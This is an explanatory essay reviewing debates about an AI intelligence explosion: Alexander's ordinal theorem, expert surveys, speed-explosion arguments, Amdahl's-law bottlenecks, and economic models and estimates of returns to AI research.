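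Hall makes the same comparison with science as Goertzel but draws a different conclusion about speed. He argues that the feedback can't start until there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He adds that a human-level AI would need one of the ten or so largest supercomputers of 2007, that early versions would be full of bugs, and that even people take about a decade to become experts in a field.

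Some of this is out of date. Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but AI now writes software much more widely than it drives trucks. If Loosemore and Goertzel are right, copying an AI also seems to supply the community almost at once.

Yet Hall doubts that copies would be enough. Science often needs a maverick to argue against the orthodox view, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift, and a research community succeeds partly because its members have different biases. A million copies of one AI would have the same biases, so they could do a great deal of work and still all miss the same idea. Their owners could reduce this problem by training them differently, but producing real variety would take longer than copying a file.

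The economist Robin Hanson expects gradual progress for another reason. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes his comparison of minds with cities, whose parts depend on one another in so many ways that small improvements work better than a grand redesign. The reply is that an AI could make thousands of small improvements quickly, without a grand redesign. That seems right, but the speed would then have to come from the number of improvements rather than from one brilliant insight.

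Hall ends by claiming that if human intelligence has no ceiling, people could eventually understand anything a machine discovers. This conflicts with Loosemore and Goertzel's comparison of people with mice. The machines would be faster and have more capacity, but they wouldn't be a different kind of mind. People might still be unable to keep up if understanding a discovery took them ten thousand years.

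### Alexander's theorem

Samuel Alexander tries to settle part of the question with mathematics. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω × ω and larger ordinals.

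A computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints that program stands for 1. If a program prints only programs that stand for ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. A program that forever prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore stands for ω. To get further, a person has to spot the pattern and find a way beyond it, and Alexander thinks each step takes more intelligence than the last. He defines a machine's level as the smallest ordinal larger than all those whose programs the machine knows to stand for ordinals.

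Now suppose that machine A designs machine B:

1. A knows B's code, so A can write a program that prints every ordinal program B will ever recognise.
2. A also knows that B is never wrong about mathematics, so A knows that everything on this list is genuine.
3. A's new program is therefore genuine too, and it stands for a larger ordinal than anything on the list.
4. So A's level is higher than B's.

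Under these assumptions, no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. Alexander also proves a result that doesn't depend on accepting his measure. A series of machines in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next can't go on forever, because a descending series of ordinals always ends. For example, the next step down from ω has to be a whole number, such as a million, and then at most a million steps remain.

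The proof is sound, but its assumptions are very strong. It assumes that the machines run forever in isolation and do nothing except state facts. Speed therefore has no effect on a machine's level, and a machine that does in a day what its designer does in a thousand years could still have the lower level. The proof doesn't rule out faster hardware, the route Loosemore and Goertzel favour.

A real designer also wouldn't know that its creation is always right, so step 2 fails. Engineers who train a neural network have its code and all its internal numbers, but they can't be sure that it will never believe a mathematical falsehood.

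Alexander considers the objection that B might learn new things after A creates it. He answers that B will have made only finitely many observations at any moment, so someone could tell A about all of them. But this compares B with a designer that has been given all of B's observations, and real designers don't have them.

Alexander himself admits another loophole. Two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep that half secret. Neither would know all of the code, so the third could be more intelligent than both. He concludes that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", and the theorem supports no stronger claim about real machines.

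### Powerful AI with slow effects

Some critics think the argument about self-improvement leaves out what matters. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades while people stay in control of it.

They separate several stages that discussions of AI often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using them, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor, they gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked. A better motor wouldn't have made this happen much sooner.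 AI faces the same delays, and in areas such as medicine it also has to pass safety tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that comparing human and machine intelligence is very useful. They care more about power, the ability to change the world, and point out that people get most of their power from technology. Better AI can make people more powerful too, as long as they don't hand control over to it.

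In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they clarified that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Later that year they wrote a joint article with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Both sides agreed that strong AGI, if built and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. This important concession means the two groups disagree less about what such a machine would do than about whether it will arrive soon.

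The essay's case is convincing for hospitals, courts and factories but weaker for AI research, because a company that invents a better model can use it in its own laboratory the same day. There could therefore be an intelligence explosion without a singularity.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the delay as a "diffusion gap" between the first AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI actually does half of them. It gives a 25 per cent chance that this gap will be under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread through most jobs that could use it, but AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Unlike electric motors, AI could also shorten the gap by becoming extremely good at managing its own introduction.

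Most forecasters expect something closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, at least in the near term. Tetlock (2026) and his co-authors surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. The usual medium-term forecast is 2 per cent, and after ten years the difference would leave the American economy about 5 per cent larger. In another survey of experts, reviewed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median prediction was that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". That fits a comparison with electricity well, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if AGI arrived before then.

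### What experts expect after human-level AI

Surveys usually ask when human-level AI will arrive, and few ask what would follow. The classic exception is the one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. How likely was it that within 2 years, or within 30, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions? The median answers were:

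| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| **All** | **170** | **10%** | **75%** |

Most respondents thought a fast transition unlikely but a slower one probable. The overall figures depend heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 42 per cent of the answers and attracted people already committed to general AI. The most-cited authors gave about even odds of a transition even within 30 years. Goertzel's 2026 forecast of a "way superhuman" AGI within about three years would have been a minority view in every group, including the one closest to his own.

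Goertzel had helped run a smaller survey at the 2009 AGI conference. The median dates its 21 participants gave for a 50% chance were 2040 for AI passing the Turing test and 2045 for AI doing research worthy of a Nobel prize. That suggests a gap of about five years between the two, although a single Nobel-level machine would still fall short of superintelligence.

More recent surveys are larger but address the gap less directly. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, some of whom considered a version of the explosion argument in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the survey, reports that a majority of this group thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.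 This is more support than the 2-year figures above would suggest, but the question was about the pace of technology, and research might become much faster without superintelligence.

Survey answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next survey in the series, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and use might account for part of it, but so might careless reading of a long questionnaire. Only 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and the sample probably contains too few researchers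 from the leading AI companies.

Researchers now take the possibility of an explosion more seriously than the Dartmouth audience did, but they still disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided on the risks, the timing and whether an explosion is possible.

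In the newest poll, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers separately about AGI, self-improvement and superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and 26.2 per cent thought AI could already improve itself recursively, but only 5.9 per cent thought superintelligence existed. At least a fifth of the researchers therefore believe that recursive self-improvement has begun but has not yet produced a superintelligence. They may expect one soon, or they may have a weak kind of self-improvement in mind, since the poll's definition requires only that a system contribute to building a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help.

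## Whether faster thinking means faster progress

Most of the sceptics' objections are about whether machines can keep getting smarter, but one part of the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that. If a human-level mind is a program, its owners can move it to a faster computer, where it does the same thinking in less time and so gets more work done, even if it never has an idea that the slower version couldn't have had.

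### The same mind on a faster machine

In Loosemore and Goertzel's terms, a mind that moves to a better computer gets "faster" but not "smarter". They still count that as a gain in intelligence, because even a mind with human-level creativity would achieve more at a thousand times the speed.

At that speed, a machine could do 1,000 days of thinking, or about 2.7 years, in one day, and ten years of work in about 3.7 days. Hall estimated that such a mind could read an average book in one second, take a college course in 10 minutes, write a well-researched book in 2 or 3 hours, and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Most of these figures are reasonable. Ten minutes is equivalent to 167 hours of study, and two weeks to 38 years of work. But one second is equivalent to only 17 minutes of reading, which isn't enough for the "full comprehension" he had in mind.

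Hall expected machines this fast within ten years of the first human-level AI, at no extra cost. He relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, but his forecast needed a doubling every year. More transistors also don't necessarily make a chip faster. Clock rates stopped rising in about 2004, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). Walsh notes in a book extract on Scroll.in that computers now improve mainly by doing more things at once. Loosemore and Goertzel called faster hardware the more "mundane and reliable" route in 2011, when its simplest form, raising clock rates, had already stalled.

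This doesn't defeat the argument, because a brain also does a huge number of things at once. Engineers could spread a brain emulation over many processors, and adding more would speed it up until the processors spent most of their time waiting for one another.

### The speed explosion

The speed explosion that Chalmers describes goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who set out the argument in 1985. Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AIs take over the job:

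1. The first AIs run at human speed, so they take two years to design a computer that is twice as fast.
2. They move to the new computer and do the next two years of work in one year.
3. The following doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... years, which approaches 4 but never exceeds it. Ten doublings would make the designers 1,024 times as fast as people, about a day and a half before the four years were up. In theory, infinitely many more doublings would fit into the remaining time.

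In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) remarks that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, but through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. Yudkowsky had forecast a singularity by 2021, based partly on hardware trends, but he later marked his article as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from those trends.

The series continues only if every cycle consists entirely of thinking. If making and installing each new generation of computers takes six months, however fast the designers think, ten doublings take nine years instead of four, and speed can never double more than twice a year. That pace would still be extraordinary by past standards, but people could follow it.

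The argument also assumes that each doubling of computer speed takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and computers continue to double in speed every two years.

Physical limits would end the series even if both conditions held. After twenty doublings, a brain-like machine would run about a million times as fast as a brain and exchange signals every nanosecond. Light travels only 30 centimetres in that time, so a machine the size of a brain couldn't go much faster without a different design.

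But machines could still improve quickly if their speed stopped rising at a million times human speed. In Chalmers's combined version, each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and twice as fast. After twenty generations, the machine would reach that speed but be only about 7 times as intelligent as the first. Each later generation would still need two years of thought, which would now take about a minute. Another 29 generations, enough to pass 100 times the original intelligence, would take half an hour. Physical limits therefore matter much less to the argument than the assumption that designing and building a better machine requires only thought.

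### Speed, copies and cost

A better computer can run one mind faster, run more minds at once, or run the same mind for less money. These gains help with different kinds of work, though people often treat them as one.

| Gain | What it gives | What it doesn't give |
|---|---|---|
| Faster serial thought | Quicker answers to problems where each step depends on the last | A shorter wait for anything outside the computer |
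| More copies | More work at once, if someone can divide it up | A quicker end to a single long chain of thought |
| Lower running cost | The same work for less money, or more copies for the same money | Any extra speed |

Loosemore and Goertzel illustrate the limit of copying with the old remark that nine women can't produce a baby in one month. A thousand copies of a physicist could explore a thousand ideas at once, but they couldn't finish a ten-year train of thought in a few days. Hutter makes a similar point about a simulated society. If extra computing power goes into adding inhabitants, none of them gets faster, and each one's intelligence stays bounded. The society as a whole might invent more per year, though Hutter sees no clear sign that involving more individuals in a decision makes the decision more intelligent.

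Reducing the computing power an AI needs to run mainly leads to more copies of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with population growth, because the same computers can then run more automated researchers.

AI companies already charge separately for speed. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, was selling a version of its model that produced 40 tokens a second instead of 10. (A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word.) The faster version cost twice as much as the ordinary one at first, and four times as much from September 2025. At the higher price, a customer whose work can be divided would do better to run four ordinary copies, which produce as much text in the same time for a quarter of the money. The fast version makes sense only for someone who can't divide the work or wants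 one answer quickly. In early 2026, by Willison's figures, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, adds that a system that buys more of the same hardware isn't recursively improving itself, because it gets no better at making improvements. It would have to design a faster kind of hardware to qualify. By this standard, Loosemore and Goertzel's two-month doubling, which comes mostly from adding machines, would be growth rather than self-improvement.

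### How fast today's models are

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The highest figure for another large model is 981 tokens a second, which VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on chips made by Cerebras. That was 23 times the speed of the median provider, which implies a median of about 43 tokens a second.

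People speak at roughly two and a half words a second, so an ordinary service writes about 15 times as fast as a person talks, and the fastest ones 200 to 300 times as fast. Today's models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, so these figures are a rough guide to how fast they think compared with people. The comparison is only rough because people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of tokens about something a person sees at a glance.

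Results on whole tasks are more useful. tbreak, a technology news site, reports that Cerebras ran the Ultrafast service on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The service answered all of them in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or about 16 seconds per question. If an expert needed an hour for each, the exam would take more than a year of full-time work. But the figures come from Cerebras, which makes the chips, and speed doesn't show whether the answers are right.

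Ultrafast is an example of a machine that is faster but not smarter, since Cerebras (2026) emphasizes that the model is the same. It also shows that serial speed has kept increasing after clock rates stopped rising.

Two things limit a language model's speed. It has to finish each token before it can start the next, and for every token the computer has to move many of the model's internal numbers from memory to the processors. Bigger models have more numbers to move, so they are usually slower. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says that AI developers have always had to choose between speed and intelligence. If the first human-level AGI is much bigger than today's models, it might therefore be quite slow, and its owners might have to wait for new hardware before it could think much faster than a person.

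### The fast-thinking dog

The best-known objection to the speed argument uses Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that such a dog still wouldn't play chess. Human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, makes a similar point about calculators, which have done arithmetic far faster than people for decades without anyone thinking them intelligent.

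Yampolskiy replies that nobody has done the experiment. A dog's brain is a network of neurons very similar to ours, and people have taught some animals sign language and basic arithmetic. He thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, but that we could only find out by simulating one.

His other example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech. A faster chip of the same kind could do it, so speed does create a new ability here, because the task has a deadline. But given enough memory, the 286 could have transcribed a recording overnight, whereas there is little reason to think an ordinary dog would ever learn chess, however long it had.

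Walsh seems right that speed can't give a dog an ability it lacks, but Loosemore and Goertzel's argument starts with an AGI that can already do human work, and only requires speed to multiply the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues note that the possibility of brain emulation undermines Walsh's objection, since a fast copy of a physicist's brain would have a physicist's abilities from the start.

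Walsh's remark about experience is harder to answer. A fast mind could read a library in a few weeks, but it couldn't gain ten years' experience of running a laboratory in four days, because the laboratory would still operate at its usual pace.

Hall asks whether a fast AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself at an exponential rate. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and says that people such as Newton and Einstein seem to have seen things that others couldn't, however long they took. If he is right, how much a speed-up helps depends heavily on how intelligent the mind is. Loosemore and Goertzel's AGI would meet his standard, since it matches the best researchers, but a machine of average human ability might not.

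### The view from inside and outside

Hutter asks who would notice an explosion. He imagines software minds, which he calls insiders, living in a simulated world while ordinary people watch from outside.

If the whole simulated world speeds up, its inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts, conversations and clocks all speed up together. If they can see out, the outside world seems slower, but its people seem no less intelligent. Vinge thought that a human-like mind running a million times as fast would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years.

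The outsiders see everything in the simulated world get faster. At first they can record events and play them back in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually their equipment can't keep up. By then the simulated world may look like random noise, because well-compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion could happen without either the outsiders or those inside the simulation experiencing a rise in intelligence.

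Intelligence might not rise at all. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a player who already knew the perfect strategy couldn't become more intelligent, however fast they thought. Hutter thinks the real world probably leaves far more room above the human level, but he can't rule out that people are already close to the limit.

However, if fast minds worked on problems that people care about, outsiders could judge them by whether the new drugs worked and the new aeroplanes flew, without understanding how the minds had designed them. Hutter's second kind of explosion, in which the simulated world converts more and more matter into computers, would be very hard to miss. He expects that people would try to flee at first but eventually find that they couldn't.

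His analysis is most useful for the case of a single mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't. Such a mind has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve. But it also gets less information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. A physicist thinking at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost three subjective years for a measurement that took a full day.

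### Slow experiments

Loosemore and Goertzel recognise this problem. An AGI that wanted faster hardware would have to run a laboratory and gather new data, and some of the experiments might be slow. They give the example of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. They make several replies:

- A clever experimenter might not need to wait. Instead of growing the whole crystal, the AGI might get the same information from tiny experiments that finish much sooner.
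- Advances in nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, could make many slow processes much faster. AGI could speed up nanotechnology, which could then speed up AGI.
- Known physics gives no sign of an absolute limit on the speed of experiments anywhere near present speeds.
- A shortage of good scientists already holds research back. It would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also reached their maximum speed, so more scientists should be able to find faster methods.

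To support the last reply, they say companies complain that research staff are expensive and scarce, but not that nature is too slow.

The first reply is plausible for many experiments. People have often replaced slow tests with quick ones, and an AGI could also replace some tests with simulations, although a simulation is only as reliable as the data behind it. But other experiments are slow because of the question they answer. For example, finding out whether a treatment is safe for ten years takes about ten years, unless researchers first find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

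The coincidence argument is weaker than it looks, because laboratories divide their budgets between staff and equipment. If a shortage of instruments held a project back much more than a shortage of people, its managers would buy more instruments and hire fewer people, so projects would normally run short of both at about the same time. The argument does show that extra scientists would find some ways to speed up experiments, but not that they could make experiments 1,000 times as fast. A mind 1,000 times as fast would need that speedup to avoid spending most of its time waiting.

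Loosemore and Goertzel concede "significant uncertainty" about how much slow experiments would limit the speed of progress, but they conclude that any limit is probably far above the present pace.

### The bottleneck formula

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, known as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of a job's time that goes on the part someone can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

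overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A 1,000-day project might involve 900 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for experiments, so p is 0.9. If thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, the 900 days shrink to 0.9, but the 100 days of waiting remain. The project then takes 100.9 days, which is about 9.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times as fast.

| Share of the work that speeds up (p) | Speed-up if s = 14 | Speed-up if s = 1,000 | Most that any speed could give |
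|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 12.4 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 13.8 | 500 | 1,000 |

Increasing thinking speed from 14 times human speed to 1,000 times barely affects overall progress if half the work can't speed up, but affects it greatly if only a thousandth can't. Loosemore and Goertzel's scenario of a thousand years of science in one year is possible only if p, the share of the work that can speed up, is almost exactly 1.

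The formula also applies to the speed explosion, in which AIs design chips. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works through a case in which writing the design takes 20 per cent of a chip project and AI does that part 20 times as fast. The whole project then goes only 1.235 times as fast, and speeding up the writing further could never get it past 1.25. The paper presents these numbers as an illustration, not a measurement, and the speedup would be much larger if AI also sped up the checking and debugging of designs.

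The Ultrafast service, for example, produces text up to 14 times as fast, but it finished tasks only 5.6 times as fast on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, according to company figures reported by tbreak. If both figures are relative to the standard service, and the text was produced the full 14 times as fast in that test, then p was about 0.88, and even instant text would finish such tasks less than 9 times as fast. These figures cover only the model's share of a job, not the time people spend explaining what they want or checking the result.

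*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human work as the slow part of the formula. It assumes that AI agents handle the routine steps of a task while people handle the new ones. Adding agents doesn't speed up the new steps, because a person still has to think them through in order. This fairly describes working with an assistant that can't handle anything new. An AGI that could do research would handle the new steps too, so the bottleneck would move to whatever still needed people, machines or time.

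The formula is too pessimistic in some respects. It assumes that the slow part has to wait for the fast part, but a laboratory can run one experiment while researchers plan the next. It also assumes that the method of working stays the same, but an AGI that thinks very quickly could spend a thousand subjective hours designing the best possible experiment and so need fewer experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI can do a share α of all research tasks, and L human researchers do the rest. However much computing power there is, research capacity can't exceed

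L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If it can't at all, σ is 0, and with α at 0.9 the ceiling is 10 times what the people could do alone, the same as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises to 100 times. Loosemore and Goertzel's claim that clever experimenters can avoid slow experiments amounts to saying that σ is fairly high. The sceptics' case is stronger if σ is close to 0.

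There are few good measurements of p, and it clearly varies between fields. In pure mathematics it must be close to 1, since mathematicians need hardly any experiments. AI research is also mostly computer work, but researchers often wait days or weeks for a model to finish training, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait. Faster chips do shorten it, but the experiments then compete with the AGI for scarce computing power. The speed-ups that AI companies report for their own research give a rough idea of p, but they also depend on how good the AI is.

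In much of laboratory science, p is lower. Cells take days to grow, and a new drug commonly takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients, with about half of that time spent on clinical trials. If the trials took as long as they do now and everything else became instant, the drug would reach patients in about half the time.

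## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Suppose AI systems did all the work of AI research. Better AI would do more research, so progress would tend to speed up. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new one would take more work than the last, and progress would tend to slow down. Few people on either side deny that both effects exist. The two sides disagree about which is stronger.

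*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, illustrates this with AGIs that write research papers. At first, one AGI writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AGIs.

If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find doesn't by itself show that progress would slow down. Progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one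 before.

### The standard model

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software (how much AI work a given set of computers can do), R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress at half the rate once A has doubled.

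Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as good also does twice as much research. R then rises in step with A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger. Most papers give the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, so growth speeds up if r is above 1. The ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. This turns a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis into a number that people can try to measure.

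Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.8, then r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 10.4 months. If β is 1.25, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 14.3 months.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
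| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 25 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 7.2 years | 164 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 93 months | No limit |

The two values of β aren't very far apart, but they lead to completely different futures.

The runaway case can't really continue for 93 months. The 44th doubling would take less than a day, and the software would by then be about 9 trillion times as good as at the start. Long before that, a doubling would take less time than the experiments needed to find it. There must also be some limit to what a fixed set of computers can do, and r has to fall to 0 as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit is only slightly above human level. They expect that training the first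 AI able to automate AI research will take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

Software can also improve a great deal while progress is slowing. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes just a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. The starting speed therefore matters a lot in the first year, whatever r is. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months when they wrote. They guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because the computers that trained the system could run an enormous number of copies of it.

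### Yudkowsky's early case for high returns

Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the key quantity, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", is high. Somebody invests mental work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for thinking, gets more mental work out of them, and invests that again. There was little useful data about AI itself at the time, and he looked for evidence in human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs.

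He argues from evolution that natural selection produced humans from ape-like ancestors in a few million years, without needing vastly more time for each gain in intelligence. If minds had become much harder to improve along the way, progress should have slowed drastically. This is decent evidence about improvements between the ape and human levels, but little evidence about improvements beyond the human level. Natural selection also searches blindly, so engineers may not find the same improvements easy or hard.

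Yudkowsky's argument from Moore's law is the one behind the speed explosion. Engineers kept doubling the power of chips with brains that never got any faster. But the number of engineers kept growing, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument. Davidson has estimated that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for the graphics chips that AI uses. He warns that these figures may be somewhat too high, but even half of them would be well above 1, which means the improvements more than made up for the extra research they needed.

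Chess is harder to interpret, since Thorstad uses it as evidence for diminishing returns. Yudkowsky knew that people could read the same history differently, so he proposed that each side write down the returns it expects as a curve. Everyone could then check which curves past observations had already ruled out.

### Estimates of r

Later researchers have done something close to that by comparing how fast software improved in some field with how fast the research effort grew. For algorithms in general, for example, Eth and Davidson divide an improvement of 28 per cent a year by the roughly 7 per cent annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. They warn that this figure is especially rough.

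They put more weight on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which used the number of researchers in each field as the measure of effort:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
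| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |

The uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the field they consider most relevant, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Most of them count only gains in efficiency, so they leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning. Each omission might mean that the true r is up to twice as high, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers had growing computing power, while hardware stays fixed in a software explosion, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. This range gives very little reason to favor either side, since its low end is half of 1 and its high end is twice 1. The adjustments are also based on judgment rather than measurement.

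Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, are more sceptical about the data. Their estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models measure research effort by the number of published papers. The central estimate is above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. But language models also use ideas from other fields, which a count of language papers leaves out. For example, a design feature called residual connections came largely from work on images.

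They therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025:

1. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold, and its staff at about 0.85, or 2.3-fold.
2. Computing accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so total research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15.
3. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, or threefold a year.
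4. So r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

This estimate of r is just below the threshold, but it leaves out university research, which OpenAI uses. University research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r. An error of 5 per cent would be enough to put r above the threshold, and the real errors are surely much larger.

More elaborate forecasts have the same problem. After its first paper, Forethought published Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A commenter on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five AI company employees, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

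Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the model suits this question. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might multiply it many times over almost at once. With unlimited researchers, the model predicts unlimited progress immediately, but in reality some experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra research can help, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

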